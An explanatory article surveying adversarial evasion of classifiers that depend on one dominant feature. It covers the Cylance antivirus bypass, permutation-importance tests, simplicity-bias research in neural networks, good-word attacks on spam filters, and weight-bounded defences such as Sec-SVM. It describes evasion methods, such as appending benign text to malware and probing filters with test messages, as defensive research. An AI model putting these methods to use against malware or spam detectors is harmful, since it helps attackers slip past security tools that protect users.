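# How classifiers that depend on one dominant feature hold up against adaptive adversaries

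## What does it mean for a classifier to depend on one feature, and what can an adversary do about it?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. It might label an email as spam or legitimate, a file as malicious or harmless, or an encrypted connection by the kind of application behind it. Software first reduces each input to a list of measurements, called features, and the classifier uses only that list to choose a category. Some classifiers have thousands of features but base most of their decisions on one. Such a feature is called dominant. Removing or randomising it eliminates most of the classifier's accuracy, while doing the same to all the other features has little effect.

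Relying on one dominant feature does no visible harm in ordinary testing, where the test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. It matters when somebody profits from a misclassification. A spammer or malware author can alter an input so that a deployed classifier gets it wrong, without touching the training data. Security researchers call this evasion, and it may take only one change if the classifier relies on one dominant feature.

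Cylance's antivirus software, a commercial product, showed something close to this in July 2019. It used a neural network that computed about 7,000 features from each program file and turned them into a score from −1000 (malicious) to +1000 (harmless). Many of those features recorded whether the file contained particular pieces of text. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the security firm Skylight Cyber, reports that the model relied heavily on this text and had a strong bias towards text from one popular online game. The model scored malicious files that contained the game's text as harmless. One hacking tool went from −852 to 999. The researchers got the same result with all ten of the leading malware samples for May 2019, and with close to 90% of a larger set of 384. They had first considered imitating a file on the product's list of trusted programs, but gave that up because the comparison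 used thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to modify.

Cylance's owner, BlackBerry (2019), replied three days after the disclosure that this was "not a universal bypass" and that it defeated one component of the product in certain circumstances. In *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center, a clearing house for reports of software flaws, gave a reported success rate of about 85% and the vendor's internal figure of 50%, and judged that the attack took little effort at either rate. It attributed the flaw to over-reliance on specific details. The case involves a family of features that one alteration could change together, rather than a single feature. Skylight Cyber also measured how far the text moved the score, not how much of the product's accuracy depended on the text.

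### Scores, boundaries and ensembles

Behind a verdict there is usually a score. The simplest kind is linear: multiply each feature by a weight learned in training and add up the results,

g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b,

then call the input malicious if g(x) is zero or more. The inputs that score exactly zero form the decision boundary, and evasion means pushing a malicious input across it. With a linear score the push is easy to plan. One unit more of feature j moves the score by w_j, whatever the rest of the input looks like, so the attacker picks the feature with the largest useful weight and keeps going. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, watched this happen to detectors of malicious PDF files whose features were counts of keywords. The linear detector almost always failed after 5 to 10 additions, and the attack amounted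 to adding its highest-weighted keyword over and over.

An ensemble combines several models by averaging their outputs or taking a vote. It can still depend on one dominant feature, as the Cylance engine did even though it was an ensemble.

### Two tests of dependence

A large weight hints at dependence. In a neural network, where a feature acts through several layers of weights, it is hard to read off even that much. Permutation importance, which goes back to the statistician Leo Breiman in 2001, works on any model. Take a set of test inputs and shuffle one feature's values among them, so that each input receives some other input's value. Leave everything else alone and see how much worse the classifier does. In the notation of Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, this is a difference:

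importance of feature j = average loss with feature j shuffled − average loss on the untouched data.

If the loss counts errors, the result is the drop in accuracy. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) instead divides the loss after shuffling by the loss before. A ratio of 1 means the classifier does not rely on the feature, and a ratio of 2 means shuffling doubles the loss.

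A large drop in accuracy after shuffling one feature doesn't prove that the feature is dominant, because the model may need several features. For example, if its classification depends on whether two features agree, shuffling either one makes the classification unreliable. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) therefore also tested models by keeping the one feature intact and shuffling all the others. With two equally common classes, a model relies on that feature alone if its accuracy falls to 50% when the feature is shuffled and stays at its normal level when all the others are.

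In a made-up example, two filters classify mail that is half spam. One feature describes the sender and is right for 95% of messages. Five more features each record whether a telltale word appears, and each is right for 80% of messages, independently of the others within a class. Every feature counts +1 if it points to spam and −1 if it does not. Filter A gives the sender a weight of 6 and each word a weight of 1, so the sender always outweighs the five words together. Filter B ignores the sender and goes by the majority of the words.

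| | Nothing shuffled | Sender shuffled | One word shuffled | All five words shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 95% | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| Filter B | 94% | 94% | 90% | 50% |

Filter A fails the first test but passes the second, since it keeps its accuracy when all the other features turn to noise. The sender is dominant in filter A and irrelevant in filter B, although the two filters are about one point apart in accuracy. Shah and colleagues found that neural networks tend to resemble filter A when the strong feature is also the simple one. In the ratio form, reliance on the sender is 10 for filter A and 1 for filter B. Fisher and colleagues recommend reporting the range of reliance across all models that predict almost as well as a chosen reference model, which they call model class reliance. An attacker faces only the model in use, but a wide range means the designer could switch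 to a less dependent model with little loss of accuracy.

Shuffling can produce impossible inputs, such as the retired children that Borgonovo and colleagues mention. In network data, a connection with ten packets might receive the byte count of one with ten thousand. The model then has to extrapolate far from its training data, and its errors there are weak evidence of how it behaves on real inputs. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) tested this on simulated data with ten features, two of them correlated. The importance scores were accurate for linear models however strong the correlation, but could be very misleading for random forests and neural networks.

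The usual fix is to predict the feature from all the others and shuffle only the part that the prediction misses. Borgonovo and colleagues refine this so that the new values stay within the range of the data. The resulting score measures the information that a feature has and the others lack, not how much the classifier relies on it. Suppose two features are exact copies and the classifier uses only the first. The second predicts the first perfectly, so there is nothing left to shuffle and the first feature's score is zero. An attacker can still control the verdict by changing the first feature alone, so a score of zero doesn't mean the classifier is safe.

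### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs or revises the attack to defeat it. Anyone testing a classifier against such an attacker has to state what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and colleagues set out this three-part scheme, and the 2025 attack taxonomy from NIST, the US standards agency, uses much the same categories.

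An evasion attacker tries to get a malicious input accepted. If the input barely crosses the decision boundary, the defender can block it by moving the threshold slightly. Biggio and colleagues therefore have the attacker look for the input that the classifier misclassifies most confidently, within the limits on how much the attacker can change.

An attacker with perfect knowledge has the features, the type of model and the trained model itself. An attacker with limited knowledge lacks only the trained model, and so collects some data, trains a substitute and attacks that. In the PDF experiments, attackers who trained a substitute on 100 files succeeded almost as often as those with perfect knowledge. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2017) treats perfect knowledge as unlikely in practice and uses it as an upper bound on the damage. *Intriguing Properties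 of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) assumes perfect knowledge, following the principle from cryptography that a defence should not need to keep its design secret. The Cylance case supports that assumption, since every customer received the trained model inside the product.

An attacker who can change an input only so much can make a sparse attack, changing a few features a lot, or a dense one, changing many features a little. Spammers who need their message to stay readable will limit the number of words they change, so their attacks are sparse. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) describes how a sparse attack on an image leaves specks like salt and pepper, while a dense one looks like a slight blur. A limit on the ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes, represents a sparse attack,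 and a limit on the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, represents a dense one. For yes-or-no features, the ℓ1 distance is the number of features changed. A dominant feature is the obvious target of a sparse attack, and a classifier's performance against dense attacks may not predict its performance against sparse ones.

### Hardness of evasion and the security curve

Once there is a budget, resistance can be measured. *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) uses hardness of evasion, defined as the average, over all malicious inputs, of the smallest change that gets each one accepted. Filter A's hardness of evasion is 0.95 features, because the 95% of spam messages it catches each need one change and the 5% it already misses need none. Filter B's is 2.0.

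A security curve gives more detail. It plots detection against the attack budget, normally with the rate of false alarms held fixed so that classifiers can compete on equal terms. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, the two filters detect these shares of spam:

| Features changed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 95% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Filter B | 94% | 74% | 33% | 0% |

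The detection rates in each row add up to the filter's hardness of evasion, because a message is still detected after m changes exactly when it needs more than m changes to get through. Hardness of evasion is an average, so it doesn't show how quickly detection falls as attackers make more changes. A defender who believes that attackers can make only one change will care mostly about the second column.

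Demontis and colleagues drew such curves for Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware whose features include the presence or absence of permissions, network addresses and calls to system functions. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an attacker with perfect knowledge reduced the detection rate to 60% by changing two features. Reducing it to the same level took fifteen changes when the detector's weights were more evenly spread.

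A curve can overstate a classifier's robustness if the attack that produced it was weak. In the first round of the PDF experiments, neural networks looked much more robust than linear detectors. But the network's score was nearly flat over large regions, which gave the search for an evasive file no direction, and it stalled. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled the search towards legitimate files, evasion became far more frequent.

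### Changing the list and changing the thing

All these budgets count changes to the list of features, but attackers send emails, programs and packets. The difference hardly matters for a photograph, because its pixels are also its features. It matters much more for a program, because many programs can share one feature list and some lists correspond to no working program.

Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints on a change to a real object. The attacker must be able to make the change, and the change must preserve what the object does, look plausible to a person who inspects the result, and survive routine clean-up such as the removal of dead code. These constraints make some changes to Android apps harder than others. Demontis and colleagues note that adding a permission doesn't affect how an app works, but removing one that the app needs breaks the app. A change that meets the constraints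 can also alter other features, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. New code needs supporting code, which has features of its own that may help or hurt the attacker.

So a count of changed features can mislead in both directions. It can overstate the attacker's power when a feature is easy to change in theory but impossible to change in a working program, and overstate the defence when one action changes many features at once. Pierazzi and colleagues demonstrated the second error on about 170,000 Android apps, using code transplanted from harmless apps. They attacked Drebin and the same version with more even weights that had held out for fifteen changes. For every detected malware app that their tools could process without a software fault, they produced a working variant that passed as harmless, usually in under two minutes. The hardened version forced them to change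 more features, but the finished apps differed little between the two detectors in size and similar statistics. They concluded that counting features had overestimated the defence. The Cylance product had the same weakness. Changing its features one by one would have taken an attacker a long time, but the text could be added as a single block.

### Three questions about one feature

The claim that a classifier depends on one feature conflates three questions. The first is how much the model relies on the feature, which the two shuffling tests measure. The second is how easily an adversary can change the feature, which depends on how emails, programs or networks work and can't be determined by testing the model. The third is whether other features carry the same information, which depends on the data and which a designer can check by training a model without the feature. Filter A relies entirely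 on the sender, and the words could replace the sender with almost no loss of accuracy. It is still unclear how hard the sender is to forge. If anyone can forge it, filter A is worthless against a competent spammer. If nobody can, filter A may well be the better of the two filters, since words are easy to misspell.

BlackBerry's repair to the Cylance product had three parts. It added controls against tampering to the software that extracts the features, which made the features harder to manipulate. It also changed the model, which was meant to detect when certain features became "proportionally overweight" and so limit reliance on them. Finally, it removed the features most open to tampering, which works only if the remaining ones carry enough information and are themselves hard to change. The CERT Coordination Center expected the remaining features to leave an attacker "adequate freedom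 for tampering", though it reasoned from similar networks in face recognition and driving and knew of no public evidence about program files.

The vendor then commissioned a test from the laboratory SE Labs, which altered common malware using the original technique and some others. BlackBerry's *Bypass Remediation Independently Validated* (2019) reports that the updated product stopped every variation. The announcement does not give the number of files, the false alarm rate or how much the testers knew about the repaired model, so it is hard to judge from the result how the product would hold up against an adaptive attacker. A day later Skylight Cyber wrote that its method still worked on the home edition, and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

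## Why do trained models settle on one feature when others would serve?

Training tends to produce classifiers that, like filter A, depend on one feature even when others would serve almost as well. For neural networks, the usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find a simple function among those that fit the training data. Researchers mostly consider this an advantage, because a simple rule that fits the training data is more likely to hold for new data than a complicated one. Shah and colleagues looked for drawbacks by building datasets in which several features could each predict the label and measuring which ones the networks used.

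### One line against 249 slabs

Shah and colleagues rank features by how many cuts a classifier must make along each one to separate the two classes. Their simplest feature is linear. One class lies below −0.1 and the other above 0.1, so one cut is enough. In a "slab" feature the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four cuts and seven need six. Both kinds of feature can predict the label perfectly.

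A typical dataset had 50 features: one linear feature and 49 slabs with five bands each. Shah and colleagues trained several kinds of network on it and applied the two shuffling tests. When they shuffled the linear feature, the networks did no better than chance. When they shuffled all 49 slabs, accuracy did not change, and the networks' output scores barely changed. A larger network still used only the linear feature when there were 249 slabs alongside it. In data without a linear feature, the networks used the one five-band slab and did not use the seven-band ones.

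The networks were able to learn slabs, reaching 100% accuracy on them with the same number of examples when the simple feature was removed.

Shah and colleagues found the same with images. They joined handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to photographs from CIFAR-10, pairing zeros with cars in one class and ones with trucks in the other. Four well-known image networks learned to tell the classes apart almost perfectly, but all four used only the digits, and swapping the photographs at random had no effect. Yet one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the photographs to learn from.

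In these datasets the simple feature was at least as accurate as the others, so ignoring the others did not lower accuracy in ordinary testing. Shah and colleagues then added noise to the linear feature, so that it was right for only 95% of examples, and combined it with 49 seven-band slabs that each predicted the label perfectly. After a search through 180 combinations of training settings for each, networks of six sizes scored about 95% on test data and fell to 50% when the linear feature was shuffled. They scored 98% or more on the training data, so they had memorised many of the exceptions to the linear rule without learning the slabs, which would have classified those exceptions correctly.

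### Why the second feature gets no weight

Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a small network and a stripped-down dataset. The label y is −1 or +1. The first feature equals y. The second is a slab with three bands: it is 0 when y is −1, and it is −1 or +1 with equal probability when y is +1. The other d − 2 features are noise. The network has one layer of k hidden units,

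f(x) = v₁ ReLU(w₁ · x) + … + v_k ReLU(w_k · x),

where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The v's are fixed at ±1/√k, and training adjusts the w's by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. After a fixed number of steps, and with high probability, every hidden unit has weights of about this size:

- on the linear feature, 2/√k
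- on the slab, at most of order 1/(√(dk) log d)

The first is larger by a factor of at least order √d. The slab weights stay close to their small random starting values, and the network classifies new data almost without error.

In the proof, every example pushes the weight on the linear feature the same way, because that feature always agrees with the label. On the slab, positive examples with the value +1 push the weight one way and those with −1 push it back, and the two almost cancel while the slab weight is small. The linear weight grows by about the same amount at every step until all the examples score close to 1 on the correct side. The loss in this proof is zero beyond that score, so there is no error left from which the network could learn the slab. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) makes the same point about networks generally,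 arguing that examples a network has already learned produce very small gradients and so do not push it to learn more features.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to a much wider class of data, in which the features are independent of one another within each class and exactly one is linearly separable. If training converges, an infinitely wide network comes to depend on the linear feature alone, however many others there are. The theorem also requires the gap between the classes along the linear feature to be at least as wide as the spacing of the bands in the other features.

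This happens even though the training in that theorem is known to maximise a margin, because that margin is the lowest score the network gives to any correct answer, for a fixed total size of weights. An attacker cares about a different margin, the distance from an input to the decision boundary.

### A thinner margin

Fooling a network that uses one feature takes a much smaller change to the input than fooling one that uses many. Shah and colleagues compare their trained networks with an ideal classifier that averages the predictions from all d features. To overturn the average, an attacker has to change a fixed share of the features, say half. Changing m features by the same amount c moves the input a straight-line distance of c√m, so the distance required grows with √d. If the classifier uses one feature, the distance is c regardless of d.

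In the 50-feature dataset, inputs from opposite classes differ by at least 0.2 in every feature, so they are at least 0.2 × √50 ≈ 1.41 apart. A boundary halfway between them could be about 0.71 from both, but the boundary that uses only the linear feature comes within 0.1 of them.

Shah and colleagues computed universal perturbations, single changes that cause errors when added to almost any input, to see where the networks were weak. In the dataset with a linear feature, 99.6% of the perturbation's budget fell on that feature, and in the joined images 99.3% fell on the digit. Different types of network also had almost the same perturbation, which helps an attacker who has to work from a substitute model.

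### Ensembles and adversarial training

Averaging the networks in an ensemble can repair much of the damage if each network settles on a different feature. Shah and colleagues found that this depends on whether the features are equally simple. In a dataset made only of five-band slabs, networks with different random starting weights used different slabs. Each network scored about 75% because the training set was small, and an ensemble of ten scored about 20 points higher. A second dataset combined a linear feature that predicted the label correctly 75% of the time with seven-band slabs that predicted it perfectly. Every network relied on the linear feature and made the same mistakes, so ensembles of three, five and ten still scored 75%.

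Adversarial training, which trains the network on inputs altered by an attack, did not change which features the networks used either. In one test by Shah and colleagues, the data had ten simple features with narrow margins and ten complex features with wide ones. A classifier could withstand changes up to a distance of 0.30 using only the simple features, and up to 0.62 using all twenty. Adversarial training produced networks that withstood changes of 0.25 by combining the simple features. When the researchers trained against attacks of 0.30 or more, which would have required the complex features, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%.

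On the joined images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from about zero to between 98% and 99%, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 0.3. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the photographs. The heading "randomised photographs" in the supporting table should probably read "randomised digits", because the accuracies under it are about 50%, which would otherwise mean that the networks needed the photographs. If so, adversarial training made the digit harder to disturb but left it the dominant feature, and an attacker who could replace the whole digit would still control the classification.

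Changing the optimiser, the activation function or the amount of regularisation made no difference on the slab data. Starting from a network that already used slabs helped somewhat, but the trained network still came to rely partly on the linear feature.

### Trees and sparse weights

Other learning methods also settle on one feature without using gradient descent. A decision tree classifies an input through a series of tests, each on one feature. The standard algorithm for growing a tree is greedy. At each point, it picks the test that best separates the classes then, and it never revisits that choice. A common measure of separation is Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of spam in a group. It is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a pure group.

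Take the mail from the earlier example, where the sender is right for 95% of messages and each of five words for 80%.

| Question | Impurity before | Impurity after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender, asked first | 0.500 | 0.095 | 0.405 |
| A word, asked first | 0.500 | 0.320 | 0.180 |
| A word, asked after the sender | 0.095 | 0.086 | 0.009 |

The tree splits on the sender first. After that split, a word is about a twentieth as useful to the tree as it was before, though it is just as accurate. Statisticians call this masking. If another field duplicated the sender, it would add nothing after the first split and might never appear in the tree.

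The words don't change any verdicts. Among messages with a suspicious sender, the odds are 19 to 1 in favour of spam. Each missing word divides the odds by four, so with two words missing they are still 19 to 16. A tree limited to three questions per message therefore always gives the same verdict as the sender alone, and is as easy to evade as filter A. When the sender is left out of the data, a tree with three questions about words gets 89.6% of messages right.

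Some decision-tree programs store substitute splits on other features, known as surrogates, for each split. The tree uses a surrogate only when the value of the first feature is missing, so surrogates don't help when an attacker supplies a false value.

In linear classifiers, a penalty that favours sparse weights can have the same effect. Designers add such penalties to get small, fast models. The usual one, the ℓ1 penalty, is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose two features always rise and fall together, but the second moves only 0.8 units for each unit of the first. Producing one unit of score takes a weight of 1 on the first feature alone or 1.25 on the second alone. Any mixture has a total weight in between, so the penalty is smallest when the classifier relies on the first feature alone. A penalty on the squares of the weights would instead keep both features, with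 weights of about 0.61 and 0.49.

### How far the result carries

Real data rarely come with one perfectly predictive line and a set of independent slabs. Shah and colleagues offer their wider conclusions as a conjecture, and *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) notes that earlier measures of the bias all needed carefully controlled datasets. The argument that the bias also operates on real data rests partly on shortcuts, which are features that predict the label because of how the data were collected rather than what the label means. Grass in the background of cow photographs is the standard example, and network traffic datasets have shortcuts too. If shortcuts tend to be simple, as Shah and colleagues suppose, simplicity bias would explain why networks find them so readily.

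Morwani and colleagues took 2,048 features of ordinary photographs from a network already trained on a large image collection, and trained a small network on those features to separate two classes. It scored 93%, and still scored 90% when they kept one direction in the space of features and randomised everything else. Randomising only that direction reduced the score to 50%. A second network trained without that direction also did well, so the features contained useful information that the first network had not used.

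This confirms that the small network had learned a simple function, but it is weaker evidence that the network relied on one dominant feature. A direction is a weighted combination of features, and every linear classifier depends on a single direction, even if it spreads its weights evenly across many features. Filter B, for example, depends on one direction, the sum of its five words, but a spammer has to change two words on average to get past it.

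*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) argues that simplicity bias also holds back classifiers of infrared images. The spectrum alone gives an average accuracy of 82.6% on training data and 76.0% on test data. It is a genuine feature that mostly carries over to new images, but it works well enough that the networks learn to make too little use of anything more complex.

Other recent work finds that the bias is weaker, or that it depends on choices Shah and colleagues found unimportant. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) trained small networks on digits with a corner patch whose colour indicated the class, then switched the colours at test time. A network that relied only on the patch would have got nearly everything wrong. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent got 66.6% right, and those trained with Adam, a popular optimiser, got 86%, so both were clearly using the digits.

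Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found that the strength of the simple feature matters. They marked each digit with one bright pixel whose position gave away the answer. Gradient descent learns features one after another, strongest first, while Muon, a newer optimiser, learns them at similar speeds. When the pixel was faint, gradient descent learned the digits first and did better than Muon on images without the pixel. When it was bright, gradient descent learned the pixel first and Muon did better. So a feature that needs only one cut can still lose to a more complex one if its signal is weak. But Muon does not always help. Yunis repeated the experiment with joined digits and photographs, and networks trained with Muon ignored the photographs like the rest. Training further networks while blocking the directions that earlier ones had used did work.

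In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to the network's design, particularly its activation functions. They used a similar collage of digits and photographs, but with ten classes. A network with ReLU did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. When they replaced ReLU with a function tuned for the purpose, the network relied more on the photographs, although with enough further training it went back to relying mainly on the digits. Shah and colleagues had compared only standard activation functions, which may be why they saw no difference.

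For ordinary image classification, Teney and colleagues found that ReLU was already close to the best choice. It was less suited to tables of measurements, the usual form of data in spam and malware detection. On 16 such datasets from a general benchmark, standard networks mostly did worse than boosted decision trees, which are ensembles of small trees trained in sequence. Tuned activation functions closed the gap by letting the networks learn abrupt boundaries like those of trees. A designer who switches to trees for that reason avoids the preference for smooth functions but must deal with masking.

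The amount of data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. A model p costs L(p) bits to describe, plus D(p) extra bits for each of N examples that it predicts imperfectly:

total cost = L(p) + N × D(p).

A complex feature replaces a simple one when the savings on the examples pay for the longer description, which happens once

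N > (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex).

If the complex feature takes 3,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.1 bits per example, the theory predicts that a model will switch to it at 30,000 examples. If both features are perfect, the complex one saves nothing and the model never switches, which fits the first experiments of Shah and colleagues. Their noisy linear feature wasted about 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the 40,000 examples they used. The theory can explain why their models still used that feature only if a slab takes at least 4,000 more bits to describe than a line, which Marty and colleagues did not test.

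Marty and colleagues tested digits with misleading colours and small watermarks, and the predicted points at which networks switched features had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed ones. More data moved networks from colour to the shape of the digit. In a second set-up, more data moved them from shape to the watermarks, which predicted the label more accurately in training but were specific to the source of the image. Collecting more data can therefore replace one unreliable feature with another. They caution that their candidate models each use a separate set of features. In real tasks, many features are partly predictive and overlap, so a network may blend several and have no single dominant feature.

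## Does spreading weight over many features make evasion harder?

If training tends to settle on one feature, a designer can change the training to spread the weight over more features. Much of the early work on this idea concerned spam filters, which suit it well because each word is a feature, the score is often linear, and a spammer can add or misspell words with almost no effort.

### Good words

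*Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) measured how many innocent words a spammer has to add to get a blocked message through. It compared two linear filters trained on about 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. The naive Bayes filter sets each word's weight separately, based on how often the word occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The maximum entropy filter, also called logistic regression, adjusts all the weights together to predict the labels.

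At the same rate of false alarms, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, and some of its individual weights were much larger. Lowd and Meek scaled the weights so that adding words with a total weight of −1 gets the median blocked message past the filter. On that scale, the strongest good word had a weight of −0.63 in the maximum entropy filter and −0.13 in naive Bayes, but the average good word had a weight of about −0.02 in both.

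A spammer with no access to the filter can only guess at good words, for example by looking for words that are common in news articles and rare in spam. If the spammer has an account behind the filter, they can send test messages, starting with a legitimate message and changing it one word at a time until the filter blocks it. This produces a message that only just counts as spam, so adding one more word to it shows whether that word is good. A longer version of the search also adds spammy words to offset the good ones, which helps find the strongest good words.

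| Attack | Test messages sent | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess from public texts | 0 | 112 | 149 |
| Short search | 3,000–4,300 | 59 | 20 |
| Long search | 62,000–69,000 | 29 | 9 |

The filter with the large weights was slightly harder to evade by guessing but much easier to evade once the attacker had tested it. Uneven weights therefore mainly help attackers who can find out which features have the largest weights.

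Lowd and Meek then retrained the maximum entropy filter with a stronger penalty on large weights. Attackers needed 60% to 100% more words to evade it, though still fewer than against naive Bayes, and Lowd and Meek expected an even stronger penalty to reduce accuracy on ordinary mail. The only remedy they found effective was frequent retraining. Padding spam with good words had cut the amount the maximum entropy filter blocked by more than 99%. After retraining on padded messages, the filter blocked about as much spam as it had before the attack. But they apparently tested the retrained filter on padding from the same word lists, and an adaptive spammer would search for new words. They "assume (and hope!)" that a filter can be retrained faster than spammers can find them.

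### Training for missing features

Penalising all large weights is a blunt method. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, instead treated training as a game. The designer chooses the weights, and an imaginary opponent then deletes up to K features from each training example by setting them to zero, always picking the ones that hurt most. With labels y of −1 or +1, the loss on one example is

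max(0, 1 − y(w · x) + s),

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions y w_j x_j to the correct answer. Without s, this is the usual loss of a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. The extra term is the amount of score the classifier would lose if its K most helpful features disappeared. If one feature contributes most of the score, s is large and the classifier pays for it in training.

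In a simulation with 20 features, the rule that generated the labels gave one dominant feature a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of −2. As the researchers deleted the dominant feature from more of the test examples, an ordinary SVM made more errors, while the error rate of the new method with K = 1 stayed roughly constant. They also trained spam filters on only 50 emails each. On a public collection of 4,601 emails, the new method made fewer errors than the SVM even with no features deleted. On a second collection with 185 word features, its advantage lasted until about 20 features were deleted, after which both filters did no better than always guessing the more common class.

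These tests are weaker evidence about adaptive attackers than one might expect from the game, because the researchers deleted features at random instead of choosing the most damaging ones. Deleting a feature is also a milder attack than forging it. A missing sender adds nothing to filter A's score, so the filter decides by the majority of the five words. Filter A would still catch about 90% of spam if spammers could delete any one feature, but it would catch none if they could forge the sender so that it counts as evidence that the message is legitimate.

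The method should also give some protection against attackers who add good words, even though it trains against deletion. The imaginary opponent also deletes good words from legitimate training messages, which discourages large weights on them. But the training problem is harder. With n examples and d features, an ordinary SVM has about n + d unknowns, while this one has a multiple of n × d, which limited it to roughly a thousand examples and a thousand features.

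Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, looked for ways to make spam filters distribute weight more evenly across features. Demontis and colleagues describe such methods as heuristic, and set out to derive one from the limit that even weights place on an attacker.

### What a limit on the weights guarantees

Their argument starts from the average fall in score per changed feature. An attacker who changes K yes-or-no features does best to pick those with the largest weights:

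average fall per change ≤ (sum of the K largest |w_j|) / K ≤ largest |w_j|.

Rescaling each classifier's weights so that their absolute values add up to 1 makes classifiers comparable. Every verdict stays the same as long as the constant b is rescaled by the same factor. The largest absolute weight then lies between 1/d, when all the absolute weights are equal, and 1, when only one feature has any weight. Limiting the largest absolute weight limits what an attacker can gain from any single change.

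Take two classifiers with three features each. The table gives the most that the score can fall.

| Features changed | Weights 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | Three equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Suppose both classifiers flag an app when the weights of its features add up to at least 0.5. If an app has all three features, removing the first is enough to evade the uneven classifier. The even classifier still flags the app at 0.67, so the attacker has to remove a second feature. An app with only the first two features scores 0.9 with the uneven weights and 0.67 with the even ones, and removing the first feature is enough to evade either classifier.

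The second app shows what the guarantee leaves out. The attacker needs at least

(score above the threshold) / (largest weight)

changes. Evening out the weights lowers the bottom of this fraction, but it can lower the top as well, because malicious inputs may end up closer to the threshold.

Researchers usually measure how equally a linear classifier spreads its weights with a quantity called weight evenness. Let F(k) be the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k largest weights. Then

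E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(d))].

E is 0 if one feature has all the weight and 1 if all the weights are equal. For weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the cumulative shares are 0.8, 0.9 and 1, which gives E = 0.3.

A classifier can have a middling evenness, E, and still depend entirely on one feature. Filter A, with weights of 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, has an evenness of 0.55, yet its sender feature determines every verdict because it outweighs the other five combined. E is still about 0.5 when one feature slightly outweighs a thousand equal ones combined.

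### Sec-SVM and Android malware

Demontis and colleagues built the limit into training. Their classifier, Sec-SVM, minimises the same quantity as an ordinary linear SVM,

½(w₁² + … + w_d²) + C × (total loss on the training examples),

but every weight has to stay between a lower and an upper bound. The training program moves the weights a little at a time to reduce this quantity, and whenever a weight crosses its bound, the program puts it back. A capped feature may be unable to remove nearly all the training error by itself, as the simplest feature did in the networks of Shah and colleagues, and the classifier then has to find the rest of its score elsewhere.

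The bounds can differ between features, so a designer who knows that a feature is hard to change could give it a higher limit. The researchers used the same pair of bounds for all features because such knowledge is hard to get. They chose the bounds by simulating attacks on held-out data and scoring each pair by its ordinary detection rate plus a small multiple of its average detection rate under attack.

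They tested Sec-SVM on Drebin's dataset, which contains 121,329 benign and 5,615 malicious Android apps. In each of ten runs, they trained on 30,000 apps, set aside another 30,000 for attackers who needed to train a substitute classifier, and tested on the rest. Drebin extracts more than a million features, and they kept the 10,000 that best distinguished the two classes.

Detection fell to 60% after two changes for the standard detector and after fifteen for Sec-SVM. That is 7.5 times as many changes, a larger ratio than the fivefold difference in the detectors' largest weights. The most that one change could lower the score averaged 2.5 for the standard detector and 0.5 for Sec-SVM. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware at the same 1% false alarm rate.

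The comparison included an older way to even out weights, averaging an ensemble. The researchers trained 50 linear SVMs, each on a random 80% of the training apps and a random half of the features, and averaged their scores. About half the models are trained without the feature that would have been dominant, so they have to rely on others. Averaging linear scores gives another linear score with averaged weights, so the ensemble runs as fast as a single model. It had the best detection rate on unaltered apps, above 96%, but its detection rate fell faster under attack than Sec-SVM's. A single change to an app could lower the ensemble's score by about 1.

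Sec-SVM also changed which attacks worked best. Against the standard detector, the simulated attacker mostly added features typical of harmless apps. Sec-SVM was tuned to have tighter limits on weights that indicate harmless apps than on weights that indicate malware, so adding harmless features helped little and the attacker mostly removed suspicious ones. Removing features from a real app is harder than adding them, so the count of fifteen may understate the difficulty of evading Sec-SVM.

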